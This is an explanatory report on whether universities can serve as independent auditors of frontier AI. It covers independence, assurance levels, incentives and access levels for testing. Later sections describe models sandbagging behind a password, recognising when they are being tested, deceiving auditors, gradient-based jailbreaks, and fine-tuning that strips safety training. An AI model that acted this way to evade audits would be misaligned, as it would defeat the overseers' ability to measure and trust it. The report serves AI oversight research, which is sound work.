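# Academic institutes as independent auditors of AI risk in international governance

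## What an AI audit is and where academic institutes fit in

An AI audit is a structured examination of an artificial intelligence system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria, leading to a judgement that others can rely on. Accountants and aircraft inspectors have done comparable work for decades. Interest in AI audits has grown because users, insurers and governments bear much of the risk from these systems but see little of how developers build and test them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, examine their own work, but they have a commercial interest in the results. Many proposals for governing AI therefore rely on outside auditors, often universities and research institutes.

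Sources disagree about how much outside examination already happens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessment draws on public information and public products, which outsiders can study without the developer's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it describes safety claims as resting entirely on tests the companies run or on vendors they pick. Its description is more accurate for work that requires confidential material. Developers negotiate that access contract by contract, seldom publish the terms, and can influence the work's timing, scope and outcome.

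### Audits, evaluations, certificates and literature reviews

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations run automatically. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes repeatable tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using a second language model. An evaluation might show that a model answered 70% of virology questions correctly, but an auditor needs a criterion to decide whether 70% is acceptable. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) includes this in its definition of an audit, which requires a baseline fixed beforehand. The baseline may be a technical specification, a legal requirement or a voluntary ethical principle.

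Evaluations are one source of evidence for an audit. An auditor may also read internal records, interview staff and examine how a company guards its models against theft. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for the narrower task of checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

In practice, the term is used more loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits of how AI systems fit with other components and with the places that use them. Fewer than half of the 58 used the word "auditor", and most of those did not state the auditor's position and qualifications. In 46.6% of the 58 documents, the system's own developers took part in the audit. The researchers compare this with aerospace, which requires independent external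 auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and system-level evidence when the fault is a system fault. The sample covers one part of the field, and the researchers ran their database searches in November 2024, so the percentages do not carry over to audits of frontier developers. They are still a good reason not to assume that an auditor was independent because a title uses the word "audit".

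*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts only independent examinations as audits. The broader usage is more practical because it lets us ask how independent each audit was.

Certification is a formal statement that a system or company has met a standard, which lets customers rely on the result without reading the audit behind it. Not every audit ends in a certificate. AI developers change their products so often that certificates soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes materially.

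In a scientific assessment of published research, such as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, experts read the literature and report what it supports. Academics are practised at this work, but it does not involve inspecting a particular company or judging whether that company followed a rule. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory oversight, by contrast, as the enforcement of law. A regulator may use an audit, but the law determines the consequences of a bad result for the company.

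### The three steps of an audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and splits an audit into three steps: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence, and judging it. It illustrates the steps with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

Suppose a university laboratory wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous help to people with no training in biology. The laboratory first chooses or writes suitable questions, which takes biologists as well as programmers, and decides what score would be too high. It then puts the questions to the model. Much of this step is engineering work, namely formatting the data and getting the testing software to work with the model. Finally, the laboratory uses the scores to decide whether the model needs further tests or changes, and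 writes its report.

An audit can go wrong in its criteria, its evidence or its judgement. Badly chosen criteria can miss important harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment might neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. To show how evidence can be compromised, Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers, and a developer with such access can make choices that inflate its score even if it never trains on the material. Judgement is compromised when a laboratory picks its threshold after seeing the scores, because it can then reach whatever verdict it likes.

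Different bodies can carry out different steps of an audit. In American aviation, public authorities are heavily involved in every step. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the authorities only check the auditors. An academic institute could therefore contribute a test method or review somebody else's evidence without running a whole audit.

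### Internal, developer-selected and independent auditors

Internal auditors work for the developer. They know the product and can see nearly everything, but they answer to the company whose work they judge. Brundage and colleagues place internal audit departments, even those with some autonomy from the product teams, below their threshold for independence.

An auditor is a third party if it belongs to neither the developer nor its customers, regardless of who chose it or who pays. Many third parties work at the developer's invitation, and Stein and colleagues note the common worry that an auditor hoping for another contract will be lenient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives outsiders a supporting role. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), internal teams carry out the risk assessment, and outsiders may then confirm the findings,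 bring independent methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate".

Auditors independent of the developer include public bodies, auditors appointed by public bodies, civil society groups and academics. Stein and colleagues conclude that independence matters most where risks are severe and uncertain, checking claims is costly, and the information is sensitive. This is a serious argument for outside auditors of frontier AI, but a weaker one for universities. Stein and colleagues focus on legally required audits and do not treat academics as a separate category, though they suggest in a footnote that publicly appointed auditors could include them. They also did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked.

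### Six parts of independence

An auditor's independence is easier to check by asking separately who selects the auditor, who pays, who controls access, who controls publication, what legal protection the auditor has, and what personal ties exist. Writers on AI auditing have mostly had companies in mind, but governments also have powers over all six. They have motives to use those powers when they buy or run AI systems, or want their national developers to win. The argument about governments rests more on these powers than on documented interference.

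A developer free to choose its auditor can shop for a lenient one, a practice that Brundage and colleagues say has caused recurring problems in other industries. A ministry can likewise appoint an institute it expects to be friendly, or do the audit itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal study of AI in American government, concedes that auditors inside an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. Governments can also withdraw a mandate. Manheim and colleagues describe an executive order, now defunct, in which President Biden told the US standards agency to produce guidance on auditing AI.

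The minimum rule on payment is that an auditor's fee must not depend on its findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations about outsiders who work inside AI companies, includes this rule. Brundage and colleagues think it is necessary but too weak, because the hope of future work can also bias an auditor. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but that limit would be hard to keep with so few frontier developers. Philanthropic funding avoids dependence on clients, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into. A public university that audits a ministry's system while depending on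 the ministry's grants has the same problem as a firm with one big client.

Access ranges from the public version of a chatbot to the model's internal parameters, and the developer usually decides whether to grant anything beyond the public version. It also decides whom to invite back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the prospect of being invited back can influence an evaluation under way, and that the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, cannot deal with this problem. Governments can also limit access by refusing security clearances, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, so a government can exclude a foreign university however competent its staff.

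Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else learns of a bad result. In its letter, the Forum asks for the evaluator to have full editorial control. The company would have a limited time to remove material, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A government can classify a report. Some secrecy is sensible whoever asks for it. Canada's state institute argues for maximum transparency but would still withhold test data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. A reader can check who makes the cuts and on what written grounds.

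Legal protection matters most to researchers who test a product uninvited, because they risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise or law that shields them if they act in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where the policy specialist Harley Geiger pointed out that existing law provides for security testing of software but needs to cover research on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs explicitly. Only governments can close that gap, because a company's promise not to sue does not bind a public prosecutor. Such research might embarrass some of those governments if it examines their own systems.

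Personal ties to a company include shares, past jobs, family and job offers. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 because its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending offers. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction, and want to bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. They acknowledge that the pool of experts is small, and would let recent company employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow task. Similar ties to government arise when an official is on loan to an institute or a professor advises a ministry. Stein and colleagues say that many publicly appointed auditors already have conflicts of interest, for example from consulting on the side.

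An auditor can be independent in one respect but not in another. For example, a professor who takes no company money may still depend on the company for all access to the model's internals.

### Universities, evaluation non-profits and state institutes

An academic institute is a university, a unit within one, or a public research institute whose staff publish under academic norms, which means they explain their methods, sign their results and expect other researchers to challenge them. Examples include Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which is a national body and not a university. Individual professors do not qualify. Academics from Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and elsewhere signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit any university to auditing.

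Many of the best-known evaluators of frontier models are not academic institutes. METR, which studies how much AI models can do without human help, is a non-profit research organisation. So is Transluce, which investigates incidents, runs evaluations and makes software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1 in December 2025. Both organisations publish research, and a single report from either can look much like a university's. But evaluation and oversight are their core work, whereas a university has students, other departments and other income, and would survive if every AI company stopped responding to it. An organisation's non-profit status also doesn't show who funds it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the Forum's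 twelve members grew on donations from the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a strong interest in AI risk, and have close ties to the industry.

State institutes, called AI security institutes or AI safety institutes, belong to governments and answer to ministers. They can have security clearances and sometimes a legal mandate, which universities lack. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. China is not on the list.

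### Why international governance needs auditors that rivals accept

A government that suspects a rival's developers of cutting corners on safety has a reason to let its own developers do the same. Brundage and colleagues argue that verified information could weaken this incentive, but that competing governments are unlikely to give each other the deep access that verification requires, which leaves independent auditors as go-betweens. They acknowledge that states have inspected one another's missile facilities under arms control agreements. Companies must also accept the auditor, because they hold the evidence and want to protect their trade secrets. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust the other's state institutes to audit their own country's models. A university seems a better candidate, though it is still subject to its country's laws and often depends on government funding.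 Rival states would also want stronger proof than a business customer does, enough to trust the finding even if the audited party cheats wherever it can. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that no kind of auditor could yet feasibly rule out serious deception.

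## The arguments for and against academic auditors

Most arguments for academic auditors start from the fact that universities have no AI models to sell. *From Campus to Community Part 3* (Ruff, 2026) makes a broad case for them. Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, shares the usual distrust of companies that grade themselves. Ruff also argues that AI safety research needs five to ten years, longer than companies tied to quarterly earnings can sustain, and that expertise in law, medicine and economics is mostly in universities.

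Peer review and tenure strengthen the case for academic auditors, because other specialists check papers before journals publish them and tenured professors are hard to dismiss. Sceptics reply that academics publish slowly, work in small teams, protect confidential information poorly, have seldom inspected companies and depend on grants.

### Money and politics on campus

Universities do not sell frontier models, but Robbins (2026), in *Toward University AI Testing Stations*, points out that they train the experts whom AI companies hire to grade models' answers, and then pay for the resulting models. Under a strict definition of "third party", a university with a campus-wide chatbot licence does not qualify, because it is a customer. A licence probably biases a university laboratory less than a large research contract would, but an academic auditor should declare both.

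Universities also take part in the politics of AI. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* describes a campaign against the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. The group behind the campaign told lawmakers the bill was "unworkable" and ran advertisements predicting it would stifle job growth. Its members included New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon as well as technology companies. Membership is weak evidence of what any one university wanted, since a university can join a coalition for its research projects and have no say in its advertising. Still, a government choosing an auditor could not assume that a university has no stake in the rules.

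Academics' ties to government can be just as close. In Maryland, a new state laboratory will draw on university experts both to evaluate risks and to explore uses of AI in state agencies, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Faculty Assist With Newly Signed Legislation to Establish State Testing Facility*. Academics who help plan a use of AI are poorly placed to audit it.

Ruff reports that American federal research funding is under more pressure than it has been for decades, which gives university laboratories more reason to take company money. Ruff recommends routing that money through foundations. The Linux Foundation is one of them, so the advice involves a conflict of interest, though a common fund paid for by all developers would work on a similar principle. Non-profit evaluators have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues say that assessment organisations generally rely on a mixture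 of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. A laboratory that audits a funder might not survive losing that funder's money, even though its university would.

Ruff also claims that universities have a mandate for scientific exchange across borders that companies and governments lack. This mandate helps a university get a hearing abroad, but it does not remove legal barriers. Brundage and colleagues note that China restricts the export of "important data", while American investment reviews can also block access. They knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release.

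### Publication, peer review and tenure

Academic researchers wrote many of the tests the industry now uses. Ruff names three benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which measures how well models repair software. This record shows that academics are good at developing methods, the first step of an audit, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can judge a company.

Peer review is also less useful for audits than for ordinary research. Reviewers work from a manuscript and usually cannot see the evidence if the auditor relied on confidential logs. They can check whether the method was sound, but only someone with access can check whether the auditor reported the evidence truthfully. For their more demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that reads the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself.

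The complaint about slowness is partly right. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn, while journal review commonly takes months. But a university can publish its audit report immediately and submit a paper to a journal later. It also need not do every part of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that software monitor a model's behaviour continuously, that events such as a release trigger a review, and that auditors examine slower-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. These scheduled reviews suit an academic calendar best. A release review may fall in the middle of term, and the team would need to be available then.

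Academic auditors may be tempted to exaggerate dangers. Many good audits find nothing dramatic, and a report that the safeguards held is useful to a regulator but hard to publish in a journal, whereas a spectacular failure is easy to publish. Auditors who want another contract face the opposite temptation. Pre-registration, in which researchers record their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, reduces both temptations. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI audits, and it is already accepted practice in the sciences.

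Tenure protects professors from an angry company or minister, but not the doctoral students and engineers on fixed-term contracts who would do much of the testing. A company can also still refuse to renew the laboratory's access.

### Staff, secrets and experience of inspection

Specialist evaluators, like academic teams, are small compared with regulators. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The field of dedicated frontier safety evaluation probably had a few hundred full-time staff in total. The British state institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

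In November 2026, New York State announced a centre at Binghamton University that would test frontier AI systems and train safety experts. The governor's office described the testing as "independent", according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) puts the number of scientists at more than 80. If they keep teaching and working on their own projects, the centre would have the equivalent of far fewer than 80 full-time auditors.

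The centre will use computing power from Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). SUNY, the state's public university system, puts the consortium's public and private funding at more than $500 million. Empire AI's newest machine cost $40 million, and *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), from the governor's office, calls it the country's most powerful academic research computer. This partly answers the objection that universities lack equipment. But a company will normally keep a secret model on its own computers, even if the university has enough computing power to run it.

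Campuses are open to visitors, share networks and have a steady turnover of students, so developers have reason to worry about their secrets. Companies also have security failures, and Brundage and colleagues cite at least two frontier developers that lost research secrets to theft. They propose keeping the most sensitive material off the auditor's premises. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops, and different people can see different parts of the evidence. Software can also run a test inside a sealed computing environment that hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK's institute have tried a system of this kind, but only on small models outside normal service. On-site work also creates a problem for academics, because a doctoral student cannot base a public thesis on material that cannot leave the site.

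The objection that academics lack inspection experience is harder to answer. Testing a model is laboratory work, but assessing a company's records and staff takes other skills, such as noticing which documents are missing. Accounting and security firms do this regularly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that academics have audited algorithms from the outside, often with real effect. However, almost no one has much experience auditing frontier companies from the inside, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Paić and Serkin (2025) call on academics to lead by researching risks and helping with international standards, which is closer to what universities already do than inspecting companies.

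### The proposal for university testing stations

Robbins's essay, published in December 2026, proposes a kind of audit that avoids several of these problems. Publicly funded university testing stations would employ scholars to test AI models in their own fields and would publish every result, including failures. Robbins is concerned with whether chatbots get their facts right, whereas most calls for independent testing concern safety. An oncologist, for example, may know of a new study that changes the best treatment for a cancer, while the same study is one page among billions in a model's training data.

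The precedent for academic auditors comes from agriculture. In the nineteenth century, American farmers could not trust the labels on chemical fertilisers, so state legislatures paid university stations to analyse the products. The Hatch Act of 1887 then funded a station at a university in every state. Robbins stresses that Congress was paying for tests and reports, not for universities as such. Robbins answers the objection that AI companies already pay experts to check their models by arguing that taxpayers would get public comparisons, which the companies' private tests do not provide. Companies that invest in accuracy should welcome these comparisons, since they profit from that investment only if buyers can recognise accuracy.

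The comparison with fertiliser testing works well for AI products on open sale. A historian can question a public chatbot without the company's help, much as a chemist can buy a sack of fertiliser and analyse it. But unlike the fertiliser, a chatbot has no label stating its accuracy and may change before the auditors' report appears. Academic auditors must therefore set their own pass mark, and their results may describe an outdated model. They would also have to withhold some test questions when they publish their scores and methods, because developers can train on published questions.

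Robbins says that the methods and standards are still to be determined but are "not rocket science". That seems optimistic for fields where experts disagree. The proposal still suits what universities do well. Governments could not use it to find out whether a developer is hiding a dangerous model, because that model would not be on sale.

### When public bodies audit and when private auditors can

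Stein and colleagues asked what sort of auditor the work requires. They examined nine regimes, covering civil aircraft, radio-frequency devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, securities products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity in three settings: nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They scored each regime with rough proxies, such as government risk registers for the severity of harm, salaries for the rarity of the skills and Google News results for public attention. Nuclear cybersecurity, for example, had a "catastrophic" risk rating, restricted information and 43 million search results.

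They then ranked the regimes by how involved public bodies were in the three steps of an audit and in checking the auditors. Public bodies were more involved where a few firms dominated the market and where the audit was more "critical", by which they meant that it involved severe and uncertain risks, costly checks and sensitive information.

From this pattern they derived a procedure for choosing an auditor:

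1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. An auditor chosen by the company will do only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private auditors.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit those two answers.

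Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing advanced AI for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the tests require white-box access or "grey-box" access, which lies between black-box and white-box. Private auditors under public oversight could review company governance, conduct most security audits and run standard black-box benchmarks. This division can change over time, as it did in aviation and healthcare, where public bodies first learned from continued access to companies, then wrote standard guidelines, and later left some auditing to private firms.

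Stein and colleagues count academics among the most independent auditors but suspect that they are less efficient and flexible than private ones. They estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people on a single threat, and suggest that it keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and industry to supplement its staff in busy periods.

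The derivation assumes, following economic theory, that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Nine cases cannot test this assumption, because an industry may have public auditors for other reasons, such as an old scandal or the right experts happening to work for a ministry. Brundage and colleagues reach a different conclusion, though they do not put universities in charge either. They propose mainly private auditors supervised by the state, because they doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists and do not want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

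### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a university could do as an auditor depends on how much certainty the audit's readers need. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be and how much the auditor must take on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026.

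| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
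| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Models, hardware, records and premises | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, switch safety filters on and off, and ask key staff how the company makes decisions. They otherwise take the company's statements largely at face value. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. They would probably miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and any system the company did not disclose. Brundage and colleagues think a single organisation or a small team is enough for an audit at this level. A university laboratory with good engineers could do one now if a developer gave it access.

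AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's evaluations and use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers get. They also look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and check the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They interview people across departments to find out whether staff follow the written policies. These checks should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a hidden training run or a long-running deception. A strong university group could do much of the technical work, but interviewing staff and reviewing records require different training. A university would therefore more realistically join a consortium than lead one, unless it set up an institute with permanent professional staff.

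At AAL-3, everything the company does is open to examination. Auditors follow major decisions as they happen, study the models' internal workings, and account for computing power to detect undisclosed training. Their funding must come from someone other than the company. The remaining doubts concern very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment. Academics could contribute specialised studies, particularly of model internals, but few departments could keep a team on call for years.

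AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", is meant to withstand the determined cheating that rival states would fear. Several teams with no shared dependencies would inspect premises without warning, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and reward whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements such as one between the United States and China on minimum safety standards. They expect this level to need government involvement, security clearances and perhaps staff from several countries. A university could design the verification tools, try to defeat them and lend scientists to an inspection team, but it could not run the inspection.

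Universities so far have a small presence, even at the lower levels. Only one of the eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum was a university group, Princeton's HAL.

### An illustrative model of the auditor's incentives

Every level depends on the auditor reporting what it finds. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when honest reporting is in the auditor's financial interest. Suppose the company rehires the auditor with probability p after a favourable report and p − d after an unfavourable one, and a future engagement is worth F to the auditor. If the auditor hides bad findings, it is caught with probability q, in which case it loses R.

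An auditor with bad findings can expect (p − d)F from telling the truth and pF − qR from shading. The truth therefore pays only if

qR > dF.

Let d = 0.5, F = $400,000, q = 0.05 and R = $2,000,000. The expected penalty for shading, qR, is $100,000, while honesty costs the auditor dF = $200,000 in lost business, so shading leaves the auditor $100,000 better off. Honesty would be more profitable if the chance of detection, q, were above 10%, the penalty, R, were above $4 million, or d were below 0.25, with the other values unchanged.

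The incentives change if someone other than the company assigns the auditor, such as a regulator that draws names from an approved list. The company's displeasure then no longer affects the auditor's future work, so d falls to zero, and honesty is more profitable than dishonesty if there is any real chance of detection. If the company can still complain to the regulator and d is 0.1, honesty costs the auditor $40,000 but is still the more profitable choice. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a reform that included this change. The remedy fails if the regulator wants good news about a national champion, because the auditor then has a reason to please the regulator.

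An unpaid academic is in the same position, except that F is the value of the papers, doctoral theses and grants that future access to the company would make possible. If a regulator assigned the audits but the company still chose which academics to admit for research, this pressure would remain, so the academic would also need a right of access.

Academics may have a strong reason not to falsify an audit report, because a professor caught doing so could lose a reputation built over a whole career. But the chance of being caught depends on whether anyone can repeat the work. Other laboratories can easily retest a public chatbot, but hardly anyone can recheck a confidential log.

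### Questions that need evidence

None of these arguments provides real values for d and q. Developers may punish critical auditors or value them as a cheap source of quality control. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. To find out how auditors respond to pressure, researchers need an experiment that varies who assigns and pays them, and a second measurement to catch false reports.

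An honest auditor can also be wrong. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of these evaluations and the evaluators' independence. A professor with tenure, good security and no company money could still run a test that fails to measure the danger. How far a competent tester can rule out a danger with a given kind of access is a technical question.

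## What testing can establish at each level of access

For years, nearly every outside test of a leading commercial model consisted of sending it prompts and reading the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues, mostly university researchers, argued that such tests miss too much. They distinguished four kinds of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets auditors inspect and alter the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the documents, code, training data and internal test results that surround the model. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

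Researchers define these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, as a white-box method. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box if the auditor supplies only the data. If a report mentions only "grey-box access", readers can't tell what the auditors were able to do, so auditors should list it. Charnock and colleagues also rate information and time separately from access to the model. Their lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a large jump in a model's abilities.

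### Black-box queries

Running a benchmark is the cheapest black-box method. In red-teaming, people or programs hunt for inputs that make the model misbehave. In elicitation, testers try to bring out the most a model can do, using better instructions, software tools or repeated attempts. A university can do all of this on a public product with an ordinary account, within the company's limits on use.

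Special permissions make black-box tests much more informative. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to culture a virus may lack the knowledge, or may only have been trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues therefore include access to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and permission to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Without these, the auditor tests the model and its safeguards together, which shows what users can get from the product today but not what happens if the safeguards fail.

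One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. If it writes a working exploit for a software flaw, the auditor needs no further access to prove that it can. A failure shows only that the testers did not get the model to do it with the skill and time they had.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage because a worrying pattern inside a model may never affect a user. But the results hold only for the version and inputs the auditor tested. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

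### What 1,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose a university laboratory sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot and finds no harmful answer. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer to any one prompt. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. The laboratory can then ask how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, with a 5% chance as the usual cut-off:

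(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for trials that produce no failures. After n such trials, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a laboratory tests a chatbot 1,000 times and gets no harmful answers, the limit is 0.3%. Over 100 million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300,000. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million trials without a harmful answer.

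Even the 0.3% depends on several assumptions:

- The trials must be independent. If the laboratory wrote 50 prompts and reworded each one 20 times, it may have learned little more than 50 trials would show, and the limit for 50 trials is about 6%.
- The scoring must catch every failure. If the software that grades the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to 0.6%.
- The model must stay the same. An update after the test makes the result a fact about an old product.
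- The test prompts must resemble real use. This assumption matters most and is the hardest to check.

Suppose 1% of real conversations, or a million of them, are in languages that the laboratory did not test. The clean run gives no upper bound on failures in those conversations. Attackers are a worse problem because they search for the rare prompt that works and then reuse it, so an average over ordinary prompts hardly applies to them. The assumption that test results carry over to real use also fails if the model can tell a test from real use, however carefully the laboratory chose its prompts. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

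### Output probabilities, reasoning traces and fine-tuning

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. Some interfaces show the auditor these probabilities, usually as logarithms called log-probabilities. An auditor can use them to measure rare behaviour without having to observe it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a certain prompt with the opening words of a harmful answer. An auditor who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of seeing none that start this way. With log-probabilities, the auditor can calculate the risk from a few queries. The calculation covers only that prompt and those words, so someone still has to think of the right prompt.

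Developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which companies treat as trade secrets.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Auditors who can read this trace may be able to distinguish a model that cannot solve a problem from one that deliberately fails. A trace that shows no sign of deliberate failure is weaker evidence than one that does. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models' traces sometimes revealed that they recognised who was talking to them, but that newer models' traces no longer show this.

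Fine-tuning helps because safety training often leaves a dangerous ability in place and only teaches the model not to show it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor can likewise train a copy of the model on a few examples of the task and then repeat the test. A low score after fine-tuning is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score before it, although someone with better examples might still succeed. A high score is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new. These tests are most relevant when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

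### White-box access

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. Attack programs use this information, called a gradient, to alter a prompt step by step until a harmful answer becomes likely. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, so a human red-teamer would be very unlikely to find them. A university without access to a commercial model's weights can compute attacks on a freely downloadable model and try them on the commercial one. Casper and colleagues report that this worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, but auditors can't rely on any given attack carrying over.

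Auditors can also change a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while working on a prompt. A model that still behaves well has passed a harder test than one that has only withstood prompts designed to make it misbehave. But some of the changed activations may never occur in real use.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's activations, such as a sign of deception. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. Black-box testers can only look for flattery in conversations. White-box testers can also check whether any classifier can tell from the activations if the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If none could, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust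 its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used a blind contest to measure how much each kind of access helps auditors. The study came from the UK's state institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, not a university. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had misleading habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the two sandbagging models.

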